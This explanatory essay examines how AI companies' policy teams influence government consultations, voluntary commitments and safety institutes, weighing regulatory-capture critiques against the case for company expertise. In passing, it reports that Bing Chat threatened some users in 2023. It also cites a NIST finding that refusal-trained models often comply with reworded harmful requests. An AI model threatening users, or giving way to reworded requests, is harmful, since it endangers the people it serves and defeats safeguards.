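# How AI company policy teams influence government consultations and safety institute agendas

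## What AI company policy teams do and where governments ask for their views

Large AI companies employ policy teams of lobbyists, lawyers and technical policy researchers to deal with governments. These teams answer official requests for comment, negotiate public commitments, attend international summits and settle the terms on which government scientists test the company's models. Banks and drug makers have done similar work for decades, but it is recent for the newer AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had little presence in Washington a few years ago, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), but each spent more on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. How much of what governments then write comes from these teams is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what outsiders can see.

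### One consultation from start to finish

A consultation is a government's open invitation to comment on a plan or draft before it decides. In a well-known American case, President Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On 6 February the White House science office published a request for information (RFI), the US form of consultation in which an agency asks questions before proposing any rule. The office asked which policy actions deserved the highest priority and suggested topics including data centres, energy, export controls and government purchasing. Anyone could reply until 15 March.

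The next stage happens inside the company, and little of it is public. Broadly, the policy team picks the questions that matter to the business and asks security engineers about model theft, lawyers about copyright, and the staff who buy computing power about electricity. It then has to make their answers consistent with each other and with what the company has told other governments. Anthropic filed its response on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google filed theirs on 13 March. OpenAI wrote about state AI laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Anthropic wrote about testing models for national security risks, chip exports, security at AI laboratories and power supply.

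Submissions of this kind tend to be light on sources. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used language models to extract the citations from 2,664 substantive comments on US government AI proposals and questions. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many and universities 2.4 times as many. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, and the researchers suspect a division of labour in which the company argues its case and the association supplies the law. (Their business category takes in every kind of firm, so it is a rough guide to how the leading AI developers write.)

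Meetings usually follow. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Last, the government publishes the official text. The White House received more than 10,000 responses before it published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and it did not reply to them individually. Readers can compare the plan with the companies' submissions, but most of the companies' communications with officials in the four months between submission and publication are not public.

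### Four channels, and what the public can see of each

Consultations leave the fullest record. US agencies post most comments on a public website, regulations.gov, in a file called a docket. For the 40 AI dockets they studied, Tran and colleagues had to use freedom-of-information requests to get 146 comments that agencies had not posted. The European Commission publishes contributions on its own portal. British departments normally publish a summary and often a list of respondents, but only sometimes the responses themselves, so a company's exact words may be available only if the company has posted them.

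A voluntary commitment is a published promise by companies to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own. The public sees the final text and signatures but not the drafts, and no comment period is required. Such commitments were an important channel in 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the White House "doubled down" in September on voluntary self-policing for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. On 29 September, six companies and President Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme under which companies can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can assess its cybersecurity risks. The Revolving Door Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of corporate influence,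 writes that OpenAI backed that order and collaborated on it with the White House. The published order does not show which parts OpenAI suggested.

International AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, produce declarations, lists of signatories and sometimes lists of guests. Diplomats negotiate the declarations in private, and closed sessions with executives result in at most a short official summary.

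Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. They announce their partnerships with companies and publish some test results. The British government has also published several general memoranda of understanding with AI companies, but the detailed testing terms are seldom made public. A company is one of thousands of respondents in a consultation, whereas an institute that wants to examine an unreleased model usually depends on the developer to provide it.

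Governments can also demand information. Lau and colleagues record that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. A subpoena is a legal order, so the company's policy team has much less say over what the government learns.

### Who has to answer the comments

US agencies have the strongest duty to consider comments, but only when they make binding rules. Under the notice-and-comment process in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, considers them and then issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts have read the Act to require agencies to respond to significant comments, and a judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Company lawyers therefore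 have a reason to file detailed objections even when they expect to lose, because they may use those objections later to challenge the rule in court.

Agencies that must respond to comments don't have to agree with them. Tran and colleagues cite work by Love on 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will survive in court, while keeping their freedom to decide. Counting how often an agency mentioned a company would therefore overstate that company's influence.

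An agency that issues an RFI has no such duty. It has no proposed rule to defend, and it may use the answers, set them aside or never publish anything further. The AI Action Plan came out of an RFI, as did much other American AI policy of the period, so companies sent many of their best-known submissions to officials who had no legal obligation to reply. Congress has exempted export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced AI chips, from the usual procedure, and the Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 before taking comments.

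The European Union's treaties require the Commission to consult widely before it proposes a law. Its internal guidelines normally allow twelve weeks for a full public consultation and four weeks for feedback on many drafts of secondary rules. They also call for a published summary of the results, but the Commission need not answer each contribution. Once a proposal reaches the European Parliament and the member states, lobbying runs largely through meetings. The EU is more open about these than the United States, which has no comparable public log of lobbyists' meetings with its government as a whole. The *Financial Times* compared the EU's lobbying register with the meeting records of the Parliament and the Commission. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) gives the newspaper's count of meetings since the 2024 European election: 302 for Google and its subsidiaries,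 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon. These counts cover meetings on all subjects, including AI. Each of the three had more meetings than any single European company, as *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) also reports.

Britain has no general statute on consultation. Under government guidance, departments should publish a response within twelve weeks or explain the delay. The courts require a public body that consults to do so before it has made a decision, to give people enough information and time, and to consider their responses conscientiously. It does not have to answer each point. The government also publishes details of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. The statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so a company's own policy staff do not have to join it.

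### Regulatory capture

The usual charge against this activity is regulatory capture, in which industry influence makes policy serve the industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit, whereas many economists had treated it as something governments impose on an industry to protect the public. A state can give firms money, keep new competitors out, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Each firm stands to gain a lot from such favours, while each consumer loses only a little, so firms organise and consumers mostly do not. In one test, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found that states whose farms ran more trucks tended to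 allow heavier loads.

Stigler was describing a tendency. To show capture in a particular case, a critic must show both that the policy goes against the public interest and that industry influence caused it. One can be true without the other. A company may get a rule it asked for that leaves the public better off, or a minister may adopt a bad policy that companies liked but that the minister had always wanted. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's related warning that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

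Both conditions are hard to apply to AI. People disagree about where the public interest lies. Someone worried about catastrophic accidents may see a licence requirement for powerful models as protection, while someone worried about monopoly may see it as a barrier to entry. It is also hard to trace what caused a policy, because much of the contact between companies and governments is private. One possible route to capture does not require improper meetings. In what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described as information capture, an industry gains control over a regulator through the volume or technical difficulty of the information it supplies.

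### Lobbying figures

Lobbying spending is the part of this work that the US government makes companies disclose, so it gets the most attention. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review of the disclosures by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

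In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million on lobbying, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, according to Axios. *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026) lists $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.25 million for Nvidia and $1.2 million for OpenAI. The six companies paid for 324 lobbyists that quarter, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026).

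These figures do not fully agree. The second-quarter figures for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI add up to $4.4 million, while POGO's growth rate implies a little over $6 million. 24 ore's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report, also gives a lower total for the third quarter, nearly $6 million. The differences may come from outside lobbying firms, which file their own reports for the same clients. A company with its own lobbyists is supposed to include those firms' fees in its total, so adding the two sets of reports would count some money twice. Whatever the reason, comparing figures within one count is safer than comparing them across two.

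Lobbying reports don't show what a company spent on a given consultation. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, for example, lists seven issue areas, twelve numbered bills, the defence authorisation act, the federal budget and one rulemaking docket, for the AI Diffusion Rule, but gives no amount for any of them. The form requires only one expense total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The report names both houses of Congress, the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department as bodies Anthropic's lobbyists contacted, but doesn't give dates, officials or offices within departments. Filers can also choose among three accounting methods, two of which come from tax law and define lobbying differently, so two companies' totals may not measure quite the same thing.

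The law itself has a larger gap. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a written answer to a public notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, does not count as a lobbying contact. Companies need not include the cost of writing it in their lobbying totals unless staff also prepared the material for use in lobbying meetings. The Act mostly covers contacts with legislators, their staff and senior or politically appointed officials. If a company researcher spends a week settling a test procedure with career scientists at a safety institute, that work will probably not appear on the company's disclosure form. Spending totals are therefore least informative about consultations and work with safety institutes.

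The effect of this spending is even harder to determine. Meta's total covers lobbying on every issue the company cares about, including AI. The spending may also be a response to political pressure, since companies spend more when legislators threaten them. POGO notes that the third-quarter rise came amid criticism from both parties, with at least 99 AI-related bills before Congress. A rising total is therefore good evidence that a company thinks more is at stake, but weak evidence that its lobbying is working. POGO also reports that some of the companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit, overstated the case when he told the group in the same article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

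Critics of AI company policy teams say that companies have captured AI policy, using their money, access and expertise to steer governments towards rules that suit them. Defenders say that governments need the companies' knowledge to assess the systems those companies develop. Sceptics of both views say that when a government's decision matches a company's request, this is weak evidence that the company influenced it, because the government may have wanted the same thing anyway.

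## The view that companies have captured AI policy

Critics who say that companies have captured AI policy make two nearly opposite charges. One is that AI companies have talked governments into weak rules or none. The other is that the largest companies want demanding rules, because they can pay for compliance and smaller rivals can't. Either would be regulatory capture, but people who believe the first charge will want stricter law, while those who believe the second will often want less of it.

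### Weak rules, or rules that rivals can't afford

The charge that companies have captured AI policy comes mostly from academics and campaign groups. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed research and testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reads this as a sign that the government had agreed to let industry expertise lead. It contrasts the agreements with the response to SB 1047, a California bill considered the same year that would have put documentation and review duties on the largest developers of a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought the bill. On this reading, companies welcome oversight while it is voluntary and relies on their own experts, but resist it once a legislature tries to make it binding.

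*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also accuses governments of complicity. It cites a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. Yet the European Commission took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the Act was fully in force, Britain delayed its AI bill, and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The researchers suspect that corporate influence explains much of this gap between public opinion and policy, and they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency. But governments also have motives of their own, and the researchers note that many have built AI into their plans for economic growth.

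The second charge is closer to the view of Stigler, who expected established firms to use regulation to keep competitors out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, warns that legislators who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture instead. The danger is greater where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which is true of AI.

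The best-known person to make this charge is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who in 2025 was President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The essay described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that people must acknowledge before they can tame it, according to 404 Media. Sacks's theory is that such talk frightens state legislators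 into passing safety laws, with compliance costs that a company of Anthropic's size can absorb but start-ups struggle to meet.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reports. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), where he endorsed Vice President Vance's remarks about spreading the benefits of AI. He complained of "inaccurate claims" and said Anthropic had publicly praised several of Trump's executive orders, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that he also listed Anthropic's work with federal agencies and wrote that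 managing AI's effects on society "should be a matter of policy over politics". LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Most of this shows that Anthropic was on better terms with the administration than Sacks implied, but not whether it wanted laws that would hurt its rivals. Its 2025 support for SB 53, a California transparency law, is more directly relevant to that question. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so nearly all start-ups are exempt from them. Sacks named no law in his post and gave no evidence that Anthropic was the main cause of the state bills.

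Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the post, on a podcast he co-hosts. Fortune (2026) reports that a guest, the investor Gavin Baker, had heard from others that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic". Even if the story were accurate, it would be evidence of Anthropic's ambitions but would provide little evidence about whether any particular law served them.

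### What 17 interviews found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked policy experts how companies exert influence. They defined capture as industry influence that produces a policy outcome against the public interest.

Wei conducted 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in the European Union or Britain. The researchers did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add others, and said which mattered most in AI policy.

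Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies tell legislators, for example, that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China. They also publish rules for themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and some interviewees worried that officials then treat these as the starting point for law. The former congressional staffer said companies also move the argument into technical detail. Legislators who follow them there have to dispute the companies' claims using information that only the companies can produce.

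Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, meaning direct persuasion at private meetings, dinners and briefings. One interviewee said that elected officials feel obliged to see lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. The researchers add that many companies which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, citing two published reports.

Academic capture, which came up in ten interviews, is company influence over the research that officials later rely on. Few universities can afford the computing power to study large models, so their researchers depend on companies for it and may choose questions that suit those companies. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and said that a large share had.

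Nine interviews dealt with information management, in which a company withholds facts or releases only flattering ones. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people they admire, came up in seven interviews. One interviewee spoke of politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Some executives reinforce this deference by saying that only people who build AI understand it, and by dismissing outside experts as out of date.

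Media capture also came up in seven interviews, and includes paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting events with news outlets. Both congressional interviewees qualified this point because they thought journalists could be very hostile to technology companies.

Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The majority feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said that developers had not yet built successful businesses from their products, so they had no market position to defend. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model might cost a billion dollars. The first reason is weaker now, because the leading developers have large businesses to protect.

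Both charges can be true of the same company. The former congressional staffer suggested that large firms may want legislators to write their existing practices into law, which would spare them new spending while their competitors had to catch up. Wei and colleagues add that some accusations of capture are suspect because the companies making them stand to gain, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Sacks's career in venture capital raises the same suspicion, though it doesn't make him wrong.

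Interviews record perceptions, so the figure of 15 counts the conversations in which experts thought agenda-setting important. It doesn't measure how many decisions companies changed by that route. Showing interviewees a list may also have led them to mention channels they would not have raised on their own. Many of them worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention. The researchers argue that experienced observers are a sensible place to start because most information about corporate influence is private and the influence itself is hard to quantify. They recruited people with different politics, promised anonymity, and checked what they heard against press reports and academic work. They also warn readers against concluding that companies had already captured US AI policy. The study is therefore good evidence of which routes companies were using as of early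 2024, but weak evidence of how much influence they gained.

### What 100 news articles found

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories, based on earlier research and months of weekly discussions. The mechanisms include lobbying, political contributions, bribery and the sponsorship of conferences. They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 cases.

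The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 news stories that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from periods around four events: the Bletchley summit, the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, the Seoul summit and the Paris summit. To find them, the team searched Google News, which returned more than 24,000 results, and kept only Reuters stories because an earlier study had rated Reuters highly for reliability. Filtering by words in the titles left 683 articles. The researchers judged 181 of these relevant and sampled 75, spread across the periods. According to the project's web page, all 100 articles in the sample came from around the four events, but only these 75 came from that search.

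Two researchers read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they saw. At first they chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped cases where one of them still found the evidence insufficient. The final labels are therefore a negotiated judgement, and another team using the same list might well reach a different total.

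The most common category was "discourse and epistemic influence", meaning efforts to shape public debate and knowledge. The second was "elusion of law", meaning companies ignoring or stretching existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. The researchers found that the most frequent argument accompanying these cases was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

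The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the stories from the researchers' forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% of the forum stories and 5% of the Reuters stories. Researchers interested in capture had picked out the forum stories, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary coverage. Even the Reuters figures depend on what journalists notice, and reporters can see a chief executive complaining about regulation at a summit much more easily than a private meeting.

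Some of the categories also cover more than influence on policy. A company that breaks copyright law has evaded a rule but not necessarily changed it. "Playing victim" covers industry representatives who complain of unfair rules, and some of those complaints may be justified. "Government adopting industry framing" covers officials who repeat industry's preferred positions and dismiss others, whatever led them to do so. Cases like these can be counted without any evidence that a company changed a decision.

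Birhane and colleagues concede that their study is mainly descriptive and does not measure the extent of capture or show that the mechanisms affected regulation. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the team repeats that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, though it thinks one hints at the other. The researchers added the Reuters sample partly to offset their own possible bias in choosing stories, and labelled 11 of its 75 articles as containing no capture. Their list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it gives less support to the claim of an emergency, which depends on effects they did not measure.

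### Too much information, or too little certainty

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains how a regulator can lose control without being corrupted. US law requires an agency to consider everything that people submit about a proposed rule but doesn't limit how much they submit, which Wagner calls "filter failure". Appeal courts, by contrast, restrict the length of lawyers' briefs. A company that may later sue has good reason to put every argument and technical detail on the record. Reading it all takes time and expertise, so public interest groups with small budgets drop out, sometimes halfway through. The agency then has a one-sided record and faces a threat of litigation mostly from industry, and its overstretched staff are likely to give way on at least some points. This happens even when officials are determined to resist it, and even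 when the company does not intend to overwhelm anyone.

Wagner developed this account from American rules on pollution and toxic chemicals, and it only partly fits AI. Much American AI policy has come out of requests for information, and agencies are free to ignore the answers. Only one of the experts Wei interviewed raised information overload, citing the many industry comments on a voluntary federal framework for managing AI risk. Tran and colleagues likewise found little sign that public comments alone produce information capture in AI. The account fits AI developers better on secrecy than on overload. Wagner counts secrecy as an information cost because outsiders must spend heavily to find out what a company already knows, or cannot find out at all.

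Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical safety work can itself help companies ward off binding oversight. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a company avoid an existing law and efforts to shape future law. Synthetic data, which a company generates instead of collecting from people, can help it avoid privacy law because the data may fall outside that law's scope. Model evaluations, which measure what an AI system can do, can help companies shape future law.

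Yew and Judge argue that developers' use of evaluations is circular. A developer promises to add certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The promise means little unless the tests are reliable, so the developer presents them as rigorous science. When a legislature proposes binding rules, however, the developer says the science is too young to write into law. The proposed solution is more research, which companies help to fund and carry out with academics and safety institutes. That research then makes the voluntary system look more credible and binding rules less urgent. Yew and Judge quote Amodei's response to SB 1047, in which he called the "nascency" of evaluation science a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI made a similar point in 2023 when it answered a government request for comment.

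An argument that suits a company can still be correct. For example, if a legislature writes a poor test into law, regulators may have to use it for years after researchers have found a better one. Amodei also told California's governor in August 2024 that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, which is hard to reconcile with simply wanting to prevent legislation. Yew and Judge argue that officials who look only at a technique's stated purpose will miss how it also serves the company's legal interests. They do not say that the techniques fail to protect people, or that companies always present them misleadingly.

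Yew and Judge mostly cite statements by companies and give few cases in which a government then acted. In one such case, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final Act exempts some free and open-source systems. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems or prohibited uses, so Google got less than it asked for. Yew and Judge do not try to show that its request caused the exemption.

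### Proposed safeguards

People who hold this view broadly agree on the need for stricter rules on conflicts of interest, public money for expertise independent of companies, and better records of who meets whom. They offer more argument than evidence from AI policy that these measures work.

To reduce conflicts of interest, Wei and colleagues suggest tighter limits on the jobs that officials can take after leaving government. One of their interviewees said that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to judge which roles create a conflict. Birhane and colleagues look to tobacco control, where the scholar Kelley Lee has called for binding rules on contact between government and industry. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ban on moving between government and industry would make it harder for governments to recruit people who understand the technology.

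Public funding would address the dependence on companies behind several of the channels. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that housed the original safety institute, and giving academics access to computing power and data. An agency could then use its own experts to check companies' claims, and universities with their own computers could choose what to research. This seems the most promising proposal because it would help even if nobody had acted improperly, but the researchers don't test whether such funding has reduced industry influence over AI policy.

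Wagner's reforms target the flow of information. Courts could defer more to an agency when groups on several sides took part in making a rule, and less when one side dominated. Governments could appoint advocates for people nobody else represents. Agencies could also have an early period to develop ideas without pressure from interested parties or the threat of a lawsuit.

In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley doubts that adding procedures does much good, arguing that they discourage capture less directly than lawyers assume. An essay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, adds that procedures can worsen the problems they are meant to solve. Wagner gives the example of the American open-government reforms of the 1970s, which gave the public more access to agencies' decisions but also created the unlimited record that well-funded companies can fill.

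Some evidence from other fields is more encouraging. Birhane and colleagues cite a review that found strong evidence that climate activism can shift public opinion and moderate evidence that it can influence voting. This evidence supports campaigning more than it supports any of the official safeguards. They also admit that efforts to hold the tobacco, drug and oil industries to account have often fallen short.

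Most of the experts Wei interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. One expected records of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly, while another considered existing US disclosure laws effective because the government enforces them strictly. The EU already publishes many such records. According to another interviewee, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. Publishing the records lets outsiders measure companies' access, but such a high share gives little sign that publication has reduced that access.

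## The view that governments need what companies know

Defenders of company policy teams agree with critics that AI companies know much more than governments do, but see this as a reason to consult the companies. A developer knows how it trained a model, which dangerous abilities its own tests found, what a safeguard costs to run and how often it fails. Outsiders usually can't find these things out for themselves. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and management choices behind them. An official who wanted to prevent a repeat would have had to ask Microsoft about those choices.

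Officials who lack such facts may write rules that don't work. Suppose a government ordered every developer to watch for misuse of its models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check what users type, but a company that has published its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) cannot, because anyone can run a copy on a private machine. A policy team that explains this in a consultation has improved the rule, even if it also had a commercial reason to speak up.

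Companies also have reasons to slant what they tell officials, so the defence depends on their claims being public. If a company exaggerates the cost of a safety test in a public submission, a university laboratory that has run the test can object. Outsiders are less able to check facts that only the company can see, and they cannot check claims that companies make in private meetings.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

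In one political science theory of lobbying, lobbyists mainly provide this kind of help. Earlier theories treated lobbying either as trade, in which groups give campaign money in return for votes, or as persuasion, in which they change legislators' minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that neither theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them. The trade theory also doesn't easily explain why the sums are so small. One study Hall and Deardorff cite found that farm groups had apparently bought votes on the 1985 farm bill with only about $180 in extra contributions.

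Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbyists subsidise their allies. To influence policy, legislators have to draft amendments, negotiate and build support, and no office has enough staff to do this for every issue it cares about. Lobbyists, who specialise in a few issues, can give a friendly office policy analysis, news of other politicians' plans, and labour such as speechwriting. This help lets the legislator do more for a cause that the legislator and the lobbyist already supported.

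Suppose an office has 40 hours of staff time a week and prefers to spend 10 on AI and 30 on housing. If a lobbyist writes an AI speech that would otherwise have taken the staff eight hours, the office has the equivalent of 48 hours. Under Hall and Deardorff's assumptions, it keeps the same proportions, so AI gets 12 hours of work and housing gets 36. Housing therefore receives six of the eight extra hours.

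Usually, though, an office can use a lobbyist's help only if its own staff also work on the issue, so Hall and Deardorff compare lobbying to a matching grant. If the lobbyist supplies an hour of work for every hour the staff spend on AI, the staff need only half as many hours to make the same progress. The office will get more done on AI than it would if the same help required no staff work, and it may move staff from housing to AI to do so.

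Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those with the most power to get results, such as committee leaders. Lobbyists will leave opponents alone and seldom approach the undecided, who might waste the help. Allies who get help should work harder on the issue. Public interest groups that have useful expertise but no campaign money should also get meetings, which is hard to explain if lobbying is a trade. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes change minds, but think the conditions for it are fairly uncommon.

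The theory fits legislators better than agency staff, who have less freedom to choose their causes. But a small safety institute is also short of time and expertise, and a company could help it do more of what its staff already wanted to do. That help could affect policy a great deal without changing any official's mind.

Help from lobbyists can still distort legislators' priorities. Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) reprints Matt Yglesias's summary of an objection by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues and come to depend on lobbyists for help. Because that help is not equally available on every issue, they drift towards the parts of their agenda that wealthy interests also support. "No one is bribed, but the political process is corrupted." Hall and Deardorff's model allows for this result. In the invented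 example, housing may lose staff because tenants had no lobbyist to make a matching offer.

### What former regulators valued

Officials do seem to want technical information. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

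The regulators surveyed had good reason to value what companies know. Most American chemical laws set deadlines for rules, and the data are rarely as complete as regulators would like, according to Meyer, Boxer and colleagues (2026), in *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health*. Academic research does not automatically fill the gap, because the systematic reviews that policymakers use often keep only about 5% of the papers first found. The rest fail criteria that academics often don't know about. AI officials face similar gaps, but they have published far fewer binding rules, so the survey is at best indirect evidence about them. The survey also concerns what regulators valued, and an agency can value a comment without changing its rule.

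The survey also doesn't support listening to companies in particular, since anyone can submit data. Tran and colleagues found that university comments on AI proposals cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments of equal length. A defender could fairly reply that a company's most useful knowledge is its own test results and costs, for which there may be nothing to cite. But that reply weakens the claim that open submissions let others check what companies say, because an unsourced figure can help an official only if the official trusts the company or has some way to test the figure.

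### One guide, two drafts

The argument is easier to judge when the text before and after consultation is public. The US AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) is the first draft of a voluntary guide, also called NIST AI 800-1 after the standards agency that housed the institute. It covers large general-purpose models that people might use to do serious harm, such as developing biological weapons or attacking computer networks. Its seven objectives for developers include predicting a model's dangerous abilities before building it, protecting it from theft, testing it and disclosing how they manage the risks.

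Industry groups responded to the consultation that followed. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, said its recommendations would improve the "utility and adoption" of the practices. That is a sensible reason for taking part, because a voluntary guide is only useful if developers can follow it. But a trade association could give the same reason whether it wanted a better guide or an easier one, so its specific requests are more informative. SIIA asked the institute to recognise that misuse risk is still hard to measure, to give technical guidance where it existed and to label other practices "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta that promotes open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024.

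The US AI Safety Institute published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that January. In its announcement, NIST (2025) said that input from many stakeholders had "meaningfully strengthened" the guidelines, and in several places it had. The first draft focused mostly on the companies that build models. The second added separate advice for eight groups, including cloud providers, websites that host models, app developers and outside auditors, which more accurately reflects how models reach the public. It also added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The chemical and biological appendix runs to about 16 pages, nearly as long as the main text of the first draft.

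With some of the improvements, the institute asked more of developers. It now advised them to test a model during training, after training and again once it was part of a product. It suggested that they keep a record comparing their past predictions of risk with what similar models had done in the world. It also made a statement unlikely to help companies market their models, writing that safeguards are "often underdeveloped and brittle" and that a model trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords them.

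Other changes made the guide less demanding. In the first draft, the institute advised each developer to decide what level of misuse risk it would consider unacceptable and to define a threshold for each type of threat it identified. In the second, it advised developers to match protections to a model's expected abilities, weigh the costs and benefits, and consider their own tolerance for risk. There is a technical case for this change, since a precise threshold means little if nobody can measure the risk well. But a threshold also commits a company to a limit before it knows how its model performs and how much money a delay would cost, and better knowledge of measurement does not remove that reason for setting a threshold.

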